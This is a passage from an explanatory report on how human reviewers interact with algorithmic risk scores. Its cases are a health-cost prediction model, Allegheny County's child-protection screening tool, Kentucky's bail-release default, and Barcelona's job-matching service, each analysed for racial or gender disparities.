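Each of the three models did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, and reasonably well on the others. The racial make-up of the group varied far more. Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share, a much larger change than doctors had made by reviewing patients individually.

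When the researchers had finished, they contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model's design. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

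This was a test on records, so it doesn't show whether anyone's health improved. A target based on counting chronic conditions could still understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, because they may have undiagnosed illnesses, although the test suggests that it would do so much less than cost did.

### The tool and its successors

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth the day after the paper appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. They identified the product as Impact Pro and told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. The researchers hoped that the manufacturer would include better health measures in a later version, but it is unclear whether that happened. An undated Optum page, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, advertises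 forecasts of both costs and medical service needs, but this does not show which of them determines a patient's rank.

Other developers have tested their scores for bias. In 2020 the actuarial firm Milliman tested two of its models on Medicare data, using the 2019 paper's definition, and reported no sign of bias, though it was assessing its own product. Hospitals that buy such tools could test them too, but the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2025) reported that few of the many hospitals using AI were testing it for bias.

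*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a measure based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data, which can be used to compare targets before a health system starts using a model. Among patients predicted to be at high risk, AEquity differed clearly between Black and White patients when the target was cost, but not significantly when the target was chronic conditions. A developer could use such a result to reconsider the target.

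Spending predictions also affect payments to insurers. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) proposes two fairer versions of the formula that sets payments to Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. These plans account for more than $450 billion in spending a year.

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use a patient's race. That change would not have helped here, because the cost model already excluded race.

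Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and White patients because the hospital had recorded patients' self-reported race. But Medicare's administrators stopped collecting some race and ethnicity information in July 2025. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports that the change could make thousands of dialysis centres appear better or worse even if their care stays the same.

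## Child-protection calls in Allegheny County: screeners who can override a score

Staff who handle child-protection calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have more discretion than doctors in the American care programme, who considered only the patients the score selected. A model scores most families reported for neglect, but a screener reads each report and a supervisor decides whether the county investigates, regardless of the score. When a software fault showed staff wrong scores, their decisions matched the correct scores better than the ones they saw. Staff also investigated Black and White children at much more similar rates than if they had followed the score alone. This is some of the best evidence from a deployed system that case-by-case review can improve on a model.

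### From a phone call to an investigation

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has 1.2 million residents. About 13.5% of them are Black, but more than half of the reports to the county's child-protection office involve a Black child. State law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse, such as bodily injury. The county can decide whether to investigate the other reports, which mainly concern neglect and made up 79% of the total in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

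Before August 2016, screeners could look up a family's arrests and earlier foster placements in the county's data warehouse but had little guidance on how to weigh them, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that these screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones.

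The county then introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which its developers had built from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. The first version contained two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Each model gave every child in the household a score from 1 to 20, and the screen showed only the highest of these scores. The county later dropped the first model because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The remaining model predicts court-ordered removal, which is a decision of the child-protection system rather than a direct measure of harm to a child.

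*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the screening process. A screener gathered information, assessed the child's risk and safety, and made a recommendation. The screener then ran the tool and passed the report to a supervisor, who saw the score and made the final decision. If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the software marked the case as a "mandatory screen-in", but with the supervisor's approval the county could still decide not to investigate.

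The county has since changed these rules. By 2024, a score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 produced a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number, and the software set the decision to "investigate" by default. A score of 1 to 12, if every child was at least seven, produced a "low-risk protocol" notice and a default of not investigating. Supervisors can override either default. A different employee carries out any investigation, and the county says this person never sees the score.

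### When the screen showed the wrong score

During the tool's first year or so, some database queries returned zero when a family did have a record. The model therefore used wrong inputs, and some screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this fault to test whether staff followed mistaken scores, since showing them false scores on purpose would have been unethical. The researchers recalculated the score each family should have had and compared it with the one on the screen. They excluded cases in which screeners had no choice or no score, which left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

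Researchers first checked whether staff used the tool at all. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but the mix of cases it investigated changed. Among cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

| Reports after the launch | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
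| Displayed score 11–15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |
| All cases with the mandatory label | 66% |
| Cases with the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |

When a case should have had the mandatory label, staff investigated at about the same rate no matter how low the displayed score was, even if the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. Investigators' findings support these choices. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those with underestimated scores were accepted for services after an investigation, compared with 15% of the others.

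Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They clearly departed from these scores only in the top band, where they still investigated 57 of every 100 families wrongly given a mandatory label. Many of these families may have given other cause for concern, since most wrong scores were close to the right ones.

Screeners could have produced these results without recognising that any score was wrong. They made a recommendation before running the tool and had access to the records that the model should have used. Decisions based on those records would tend to agree with the correct score even if screeners ignored the score they were shown. The correct score is also an imperfect standard, because it is only a prediction and in some cases included information that changed after the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator was.

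De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original records and experience of deciding without a score helped staff. They suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the screen had shown the model's inputs, so staff who made good decisions on the affected files had apparently not discovered what was wrong with the software.

### The racial gap, measured against two alternatives

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. They first reported that staff had reduced the gap between Black and White children's investigation rates from 20 percentage points to 9. The county then told them that some identification numbers in their data were wrong and supplied a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated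 the calculations:

| Who or what decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The last row depends on the threshold. The hypothetical policy would have investigated about 59% of these children, while staff investigated about 47%, so part of the wider gap could come from investigating more families. But the gap was also wider than staff's at the stricter threshold for the mandatory label, which picked out 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of White children, a difference of 11.7 points. A threshold set to investigate as many children as staff did would therefore probably still have produced a wider gap.

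The combination of staff and tool looks less impressive in the first two rows, where the gap barely changed when the tool arrived. Staff may have kept the score from widening the gap mainly by continuing to decide much as before.

Rittenhouse and colleagues consider the comparison with the score alone "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compare the tool in use with the earlier process, over a longer period, and find a larger improvement. Before the launch, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, and the racial gap among families with the same score by 3.1 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from home by about 1.7 points, or 48%.

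Most of the change occurred among families with the highest scores. Staff had previously investigated high-scoring White families less often than high-scoring Black families, and the default made the two rates more similar. In an April 2024 draft, Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that differences between 29 individual screeners narrowed. In their yearly figures, the overall racial gap narrowed when the tool was introduced and then widened again, but the improvement among high-scoring families lasted.

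Two of the three researchers built the tool under contract to the county, and they disclose this. The county's summary uses more favourable numbers from a June 2023 draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues, including an 83% reduction in the investigation gap among the highest-risk cases. That reduction was 65% in the 2024 draft, which grouped the scores differently.

The risk to children may differ between groups, so a smaller gap is not necessarily fairer. The 2024 draft therefore compared children with the same potential for later maltreatment, using foster placement within six months as a proxy. On this measure, the excess in investigations of Black children fell from roughly 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. It is unclear whether staff or the score predicts better. In Cheng and colleagues' first analysis, the score was more accurate by 4.5 percentage points, but with the corrected data, staff were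 more accurate by 2.

### What screeners considered

Cheng and colleagues also watched screeners work and interviewed them. Staff considered the whole report and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a screener who looked at criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents used drugs. The screener said that a prison sentence ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

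Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed screeners about the same tool. According to the county's summary of the study, staff used the details of an allegation to work out what had caused the situation, which helped them decide whether to rely on the score. Despite training, they did not know which data the tool used or how it weighed them. Some ran it again with slightly different data to see what would change, and one asked a researcher to explain it. Some felt pressured to follow the score and thought the county discounted their feedback.

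*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions instead of interviews. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said it gave too much weight to the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision. Such complaints can come from useful knowledge about a family, but people could also use them to dismiss a correct score.

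### Reducing a gap without detecting it

A screener could narrow the racial gap without knowing about it, as a caseworker in the hypothetical benefit office could by correcting factual errors. Suppose the score alone would lead to investigations of 60 out of 100 Black families and 45 out of 100 White families, and that 20 of those Black families and 8 of the White families reach the threshold only because of an old jail record. A screener who always disregards old jail records would investigate 40 Black families and 37 White families. The gap would fall from 15 percentage points to 3, even though the screener applied the same rule to every family.

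The same screener could also widen the gap without noticing. Suppose they distrust earlier reports by ex-partners, and those reports put two of the remaining Black families and ten of the remaining White families over the threshold. The screener now investigates 38 Black families and 27 White families, a gap of 11 points. Either habit could seem sensible in every file, so someone would have to count the results by race to choose between them by their effect on the gap.

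Allegheny's screeners were poorly placed to do this. By the formula used for the larger invented agency, detecting a gap of 7.1 points takes about 1,500 decisions. If 20 screeners shared 15,000 decisions a year, each would need two years to make that many. Even then, a screener would not know that the score alone would have produced a wider gap, because that depends on decisions nobody made. Screeners also rarely learned what happened to a family after their recommendation. Outside researchers and the county's analysts established the effect from thousands of cases.

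An office can monitor and protect an effect it has measured. An unmeasured reduction that depends on what screeners happen to know and disregard can disappear when their working conditions change, and the remaining screeners will see nothing unusual in their files.

### New staff, heavier workloads and stronger defaults

The screeners who worked around the wrong scores had learned the job before the tool's launch. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started later would do as well, and suggest that they may need training in the original records. In 2024 the county planned an introductory course on the tool and feedback to screeners on which overrides improved or weakened performance. This feedback could help new staff, but that depends on how the county defines performance. Cheng and colleagues found that screeners pursued different outcomes from the ones the tool predicts. If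 the county judged overrides only by later removals, it could discourage staff from using what they know to pursue other legitimate goals.

Workload matters because screeners need time to read a family's records. The office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day, and some of the screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with a score. Experiments elsewhere have linked time pressure to over-reliance on automated advice. If calls increased and staffing did not, screeners might open fewer old records and accept more scores, though none of the Allegheny studies tested this.

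The county has already changed the default. Under the first version of the tool, from December 2016 to November 2018, staff agreed with 61% of the labels that called for an investigation. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) found that the second version and its new policies substantially raised the chance of investigation for children under the high-risk protocol. The chance that the county accepted an investigated child for services fell by 8 percentage points. It also fell for abuse reports, which the county investigates regardless of the score, so other policy changes may explain part of the decline.

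A stronger default can narrow the racial gap by making staff treat families with the same high score more alike, which is how Rittenhouse and colleagues explain much of the improvement. But it can also widen the gap, because it applies to a larger share of Black children than of White children. Suppose supervisors had been overriding four in ten mandatory labels for both groups and then stopped. Based on the shares in Stapleton and colleagues' data, the county would investigate about 13 more of every 100 Black children and 8 more of every 100 White children, which would widen the gap by about 5 percentage points. If most of the overrides had concerned White children, ending them would narrow the gap instead. Kentucky judges widened the racial gap there when they departed from a recommended bail default, so freedom to override does not reliably help the group that scores worse.

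*Better Together?* also found a reduction in a trial of a similar tool in another county, where showing staff the score narrowed the racial gap in investigations among low-scoring children. The score may have prompted staff to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. If so, staff used the score to correct their own judgment, whereas the Allegheny interviews mostly describe staff correcting the model.

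### Critics, the federal inquiry and the tool in 2026

Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published an analysis of the tool in 2023. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 502* summarises its main findings as more investigations of Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. Liu and colleagues explain that the ACLU also criticises the choice of data. The county's warehouse draws on 21 sources, including publicly funded mental health and addiction services and jail bookings. Appearing in these records can be a sign of poverty, and a family that pays for private treatment may not appear in them. The developers can defend the data on grounds of accuracy, but the ACLU replies that putting accuracy first is itself a contestable value judgement. The second version of the tool stopped using receipt of public assistance as an input.

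Research on staff decisions has measured racial gaps, and De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at neighbourhood poverty, but these studies do not resolve the concern about disability. A screener who disregards an old jail record may still see a parent's psychiatric treatment as a warning sign, so screeners could reduce the gap between Black and White families without helping disabled parents.

Ho and Burke, reporters for the Associated Press, reported in January 2023 that several people had filed civil rights complaints about the tool with the US Justice Department. One complaint concerned Andrew and Lauren Hackney, whose seven-month-old daughter the county took into custody in 2021 after doctors treated her for dehydration. Andrew had lasting effects from a stroke, and Lauren had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. According to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate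 in child neglect case assessments?*, their lawyer said the Justice Department had opened an investigation in February 2023 into possible discrimination against disabled people. It is unclear whether the investigation has concluded.

The lawyer also said that a caseworker had told the Hackneys, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." If so, someone outside the screening office had learned the score or its label, contrary to how the county described the process. The parents could not easily check, because the ACLU knew of no agency that told families or their lawyers the score.

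Popular Science's *The DOJ is investigating an AI tool that could be hurting families* reported that a county spokesman would not discuss the wider criticism but said the Department of Human Services knew of no complaints to the Justice Department. Putnam-Hornstein, one of the developers, told ABA Journal that every child-welfare risk assessment she knew of considered parents' mental health and substance use, and that the tool was "advisory only". Erin Dalton, the county's director of human services, defended the tool in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, saying that nobody should have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information".

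In October 2026, ten years after the tool's launch, the county still presented it as in use. The county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services), describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. According to the county's 2024 account, however, the model predicts a court-ordered removal.

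## Bail in Kentucky: judges given a recommended default

In 2011, a new Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for most defendants, but judges could override it. Their overrides widened a racial gap, with white defendants benefiting from the default about twice as much as Black defendants. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff who overrode a score kept a racial gap narrower than the score alone would have made it.

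A bail decision sets the conditions on which an arrested person can leave jail before trial. If the judge asks for money and the defendant can't pay, the defendant stays in jail. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a man arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, and the man spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he didn't have the money.

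### From score to default to override

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. From March 2011 to mid-2013 it used a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. The state's pretrial services agency had built the checklist by fitting a statistical model to court records to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. A pending case added 7 points. An earlier failure to appear in a criminal case, a past misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 points each. A defendant with all four scored 13, which counted as moderate risk. If the defendant also had no verified means of support, the score rose to 14, which counted as high risk.

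The legislature then passed House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011 and recommended release without money bail for defendants at low risk (0 to 5 points) or moderate risk (6 to 13). The bill made no recommendation for those at high risk and did not change how the score was calculated.

Lawmakers wanted fewer people in jail, so they set a cutoff that made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk cases. These were about 90% of all cases, but judges had been granting such release in only 32%. Albright (2025) calculates in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a default matching existing practice would have covered scores below 4 instead of below 14. The same checklist could have been used with either cutoff. Officials can also add rules that don't depend on the score. For example, some courts that use the Public Safety Assessment have a list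 of crimes for which the recommendation is always against release.

The judge made the final decision, usually over the phone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer called a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The new law required them to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. Judges heard "low", "moderate" or "high" but not the number of points, so a defendant with 6 points sounded the same as one with 13. They decided within a few minutes. To override the default, a judge had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

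### Release rose, then fell back

The law professor Megan Stevenson evaluated the reform in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. In the first months, the share of defendants released without having to post money rose by 13 percentage points, as The Intercept (2020) reports. Judges then drifted back to their earlier habits, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared. Judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores, and nobody oversaw how they used them.

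The share of defendants who left jail rose much less, by 4 percentage points according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the default, but the median judge overrode it about two-thirds of the time. The 4-point rise is also smaller than the 13-point rise in bail set without payment, probably in part because some defendants would have found the money and been released anyway.

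Missed court dates and new offences before trial also increased. Supporters of risk scores had hoped that courts could release more people without such increases by choosing better whom to release. Kentucky's experience is weak evidence against that possibility, because judges so often departed from the score and the default.

Stevenson compared trends before and after the law, so other changes at the same time could have affected the results. House Bill 463 had about 110 sections. One required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which would have kept some of the easiest cases away from bail judges. Kentucky also replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013, so the later part of the decline happened under a different score.

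### The default's effect apart from the score's

Judges who became more lenient after June 2011 may have been responding to the default or to a risk level that some had previously ignored. Albright tried to separate these two explanations using about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, leaving out the offences that the change in policing affected.

Release without money bail among low- and moderate-risk cases rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%. There was no similar rise among high-risk cases, which had no default. This comparison covers everyone below the cutoff, including many people far below it.

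A narrower comparison uses defendants with scores just on either side of 14. Before the law, those just below the cutoff were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and because fewer of them had earlier felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is Albright's first estimate of the default's own effect. That is large for these defendants, since only 16% of those with a score of 14 avoided money bail.

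The estimate would be too high if some judges had not heard the risk level before the law required it. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the default was the same and only the label differed. There, the label changed the rate of release without money bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points afterwards, which suggests that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20% or so, the default's own effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% in release without money bail.

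Albright explains this effect by the blame that a judge expects. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If a jailed defendant would have behaved perfectly well, nobody ever finds out. Suppose a judge believes that a defendant has a 15% chance of misconduct if released, and a 50% chance of staying in jail if asked for money. The judge treats detention as a cost of 1 and the blame for a visible mistake as a cost of 5:

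- release without money bail: 0.15 × 5 = 0.75
- money bail: 0.50 × 1 = 0.50

The judge requires money bail. Now the legislature recommends release, and the judge can point to the recommendation if something goes wrong. If that reduces the penalty from blame to 3, the expected penalty for release is 0.45, and release becomes the better choice for the judge. The judge's estimate of the risk is still 15%.

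Defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors were obviously low-risk, so judges learned almost nothing from the label. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, which fits this account particularly well.

But Albright did not measure blame directly. Judges may also have followed the default because they took it as an instruction from the legislature, or because agreeing required no explanation. The data cover less than three months before the law, so the pre-law figure in each comparison is less precise.

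### Overrides by race

In an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) also compared the default's effect on Black and White defendants. The April 2025 version leaves race out of its main text.

| Low- and moderate-risk defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released without money bail before the law | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Estimated effect of the law, in percentage points | +17.5 | +9.4 |

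Judges had treated the two groups almost alike before the default existed. Afterwards, White defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, and the gap appeared even between people with the same risk score. Among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, there was no consistent gap before or after.

The checklist alone would have produced some racial difference. Black defendants scored 6.4 points on average and White defendants 5.3, so more Black defendants fell outside the default. If judges had always followed the default, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to avoid money bail. The actual gap, over all cases, was 9.3 points. The remaining 6 points arose when judges decided whether to follow the default.

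### Between courts and within them

Most of the gap between Black and White defendants came from differences between judges. Judges who saw mainly White defendants followed the default more often, for defendants of both races. When Albright allowed each judge to have a separate response to the law, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Only a small part of it seems to come from individual judges overriding the default more readily for Black defendants.

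As an example, two hypothetical judges each decide 1,000 cases in which the default is release, and each treats Black and White defendants exactly alike.

| | White defendants | Released without money bail | Black defendants | Released without money bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 950 | 475 (50%) | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Judge B | 600 | 180 (30%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| Both | 1,550 | 655 (42%) | 450 | 145 (32%) |

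The two courts combined show a gap of 10 percentage points, but neither court has a gap on its own. Judge B could review all 1,000 decisions and find nothing wrong, because the gap depends on how lenient Judge A is and who gets arrested in Judge A's county, and Judge B's files contain neither fact.

Now suppose that Judge B instead follows the default for 32% of White defendants and 27% of Black defendants. Judge B's overall rate is still 30%, but the gap across both courts grows to more than 13 points. Judge B's five-point difference could in principle be found in the judge's own records, but detecting it reliably would take about 2,700 decisions, by the formula used for the larger invented agency. Kentucky's judges made about 330 each, on average, in the 27 months that Albright studied. In more than half of the state's counties, fewer than one defendant in twenty was Black, which left many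 judges with very few Black defendants to compare with White ones.

*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found evidence both that judges in counties with more White residents responded more to the default and that the same judge was more likely to override it for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar White one. The 2024 analysis gives much more weight to the differences between courts. Stevenson's results also support this emphasis, because the reform had no remaining effect on racial disparities in release once the analysis allowed each circuit court to follow its own trend.

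It is less clear why the courts differed. Among the 114 judges with enough cases to compare, those whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher had a response to the default that was about 4 points weaker. Albright suggests that judges, who are elected in Kentucky, may have expected the default to give them less political cover in racially mixed places. But the relationship is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural. City judges may have responded less for reasons that have little to do with race, such as local crime or a more crowded jail docket, though Black defendants would have borne most of the consequences either way.

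In both accounts, outside researchers found the gap using records they had pooled from the state's Administrative Office of the Courts. A judge who cited "flight risk" on the phone may well have been right about that defendant. The pretrial officers heard many such calls, but they too dealt with one defendant at a time.

### Judges and recommendations elsewhere

Other officials have responded strongly to recommendations. Albright cites a study by David Hausman of US immigration detention, where release rates fell by 50% after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the two effects are harder to separate than in the Kentucky data. Older research on criminal sentencing found that when someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence, judges' sentences moved in the direction of the error.

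The Kentucky studies show how often judges depart from a recommendation, but not whether the departures are wise. To assess that, researchers need to know what jailed defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, whose work Albright cites, relied on courts' almost random assignment of cases to judges to estimate it. They compared each judge's discretionary overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of people. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other tenth beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

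Such overreactions fit the idea that judges worry about blame. The same economists also found, Albright notes, that judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. A judge in the weaker 90% would have trouble learning that from experience, since the defendants they jail unnecessarily never get the chance to prove them wrong.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to the algorithm. Kosuke Imai and colleagues gave the judge the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation in some cases but not in others. The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on racial differences in them. A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, found that the recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and that following them automatically would have been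 less accurate than leaving the decisions to the judge.

The two results are easier to reconcile if we separate the score from the recommendation. Angelova and colleagues used the algorithm to rank defendants and held the number of releases fixed. The Wisconsin analysis evaluated the recommendations, including the cutoffs that officials had chosen, so a badly placed cutoff would have made a good ranking look inaccurate. The trial also took place in a single county, and judges elsewhere might respond differently.

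Albright points out that Stevenson and Doleac found a similar racial pattern in Virginia, where judges received a risk score at sentencing and were more likely to follow its lenient recommendations for White defendants. There, however, the overall racial gap in sentences stayed about the same after the tool was introduced.

### Kentucky since the reform

Proposals for change have focused on the score. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article on the *Kentucky Law Journal*'s website, recommends more research, training for judges and perhaps a complete overhaul of the algorithm. Of these, training comes closest to addressing the step where most of the gap arose. A bill before the Kentucky General Assembly (2019) would have required regular checks that the tool predicted risk accurately for every racial group. Those checks would not have covered the overrides, but another part of the bill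 might have reduced them by reserving money bail for certain high-risk defendants. The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *KY HB467* (2019).

Money bail has remained common in Kentucky. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* reports that nearly 60% of cases involve it, with large differences between counties. In 2024 the legislature passed the "Safer Kentucky Act" over the governor's veto, which The Bail Project's *With Dangerous Veto Override* condemned as misguided. Among other things, the act put a $5,000 cap on the bail that charities can pay for defendants. *Justice on a Budget*, which examines that cap, describes continuing racial, geographic and economic disparities in the state's pretrial system.

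It is unclear how often judges in 2026 follow the default the legislature introduced in 2011, or whether they still follow it more often in counties where most defendants are White. Albright's figures on race end in June 2013, when the old checklist was still in use.

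## A Barcelona job service: human and automated stages in one sequence

At Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, people make decisions both before and after the software runs, whereas a Kentucky judge decides after hearing a recommendation. An analyst chooses search terms, software finds registered jobseekers who match them, the analyst picks some of these for a shortlist, and an employer chooses from the shortlist. Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited this process in *Applied and Filtered*, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Women made up a similar share of the people hired and the people registered, but they reached the shortlist for full-time and mid-salary jobs much less often than men.

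### The seven stages

The agency searches for candidates with TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.

| Stage | Who or what decides | What the agency records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An employer submits a vacancy | The employer, who sets the requirements, hours and pay | The vacancy, with no documented check of its content |
| 2. The agency gives the vacancy to one analyst | The agency | Nothing that would allow it to compare analysts' decisions |
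| 3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords | The analyst | No keywords |
| 4. TalentClue searches and ranks the profiles | The software, within the analyst's filters | Neither the filters nor the matching rules, which the vendor keeps secret |
| 5. TalentClue returns a list | The software | The matches, but not the people left out |
| 6. The analyst reviews the list and makes a shortlist | The analyst | Each candidate's status, but no reasons |
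| 7. The employer interviews and hires | The employer | Outcomes, but not systematically |

Small differences in the keywords used at stage 3 could greatly affect which candidates a search finds. Spanish job titles often have masculine and feminine forms, so a search for *camarero* (waiter) could miss a woman whose profile says *camarera*. That depends on whether TalentClue matches exact words, similar spellings or similar meanings, and the vendor did not tell the agency or the auditor which it does. TalentClue also lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency has no record of when they do.

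At stage 6, an analyst could read every profile on the list and still not know who was missing, and the agency can't find out later either. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the data contain almost none. They may not have registered, searches or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

### Equal totals and unequal shortlists

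Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. These shares imply that women were hired at about 0.93 times the rate of men, well above the four-fifths mark. The 49.8% figure is uncertain because the agency does not systematically learn whom employers hire.

The shortlisting rates look different once they are split by type of job:

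| Type of job | Women | Men | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

For mid-salary jobs, the ratio is 7.43 ÷ 9.45 = 0.786. Out of 1,000 entries for each sex, about 74 women and 95 men reached the shortlist.

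Totals can hide such a gap when women and men are candidates for different kinds of job. Suppose a job service considers 1,000 women and 1,000 men. For full-time jobs, it shortlists 36 of 400 women (9%) and 96 of 800 men (12%). Everyone else is a candidate for part-time work, for which the service shortlists 12% of each sex. Overall, it shortlists 10.8% of the women and 12% of the men, a ratio of 0.90, although the ratio for full-time jobs is 0.75.

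In Barcelona, differences between women and men appeared both before and after the analyst made a shortlist. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men, and women's matches paid less in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of the shortlist, so matched women reached the shortlist at less than half the rate of matched men. In healthcare, women made up 70.7% of the matched candidates, and their share rose by 4.9 percentage points on the shortlist. Most sectors showed no significant change at this step.

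Some of the gap may come from a preference against overqualified candidates. Candidates with degrees or higher vocational training reached the shortlist about 40% less often than high school graduates, perhaps because employers with entry-level vacancies did not want overqualified staff. Women made up around 60% of several of the more educated groups, but only 37% of people with a secondary certificate. An analyst who skipped overqualified candidates regardless of sex would therefore have shortlisted fewer women.

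### A gap that narrowed

The difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to about 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from roughly 18% to 9%, possibly because more people were competing for each vacancy. A falling overall rate shrinks the gap in percentage points even if the ratio between women's and men's rates stays the same.

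A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Assuming equal numbers of women and men, the 2017 figures imply rates of about 15% for women and 21% for men, a ratio of 0.69. Halving both rates would have left a gap of about 3.3 percentage points. The actual gap of 1.3 points implies a ratio of about 0.87, so women's relative position also improved. The audit found no record of retraining or a deliberate intervention to explain the improvement.

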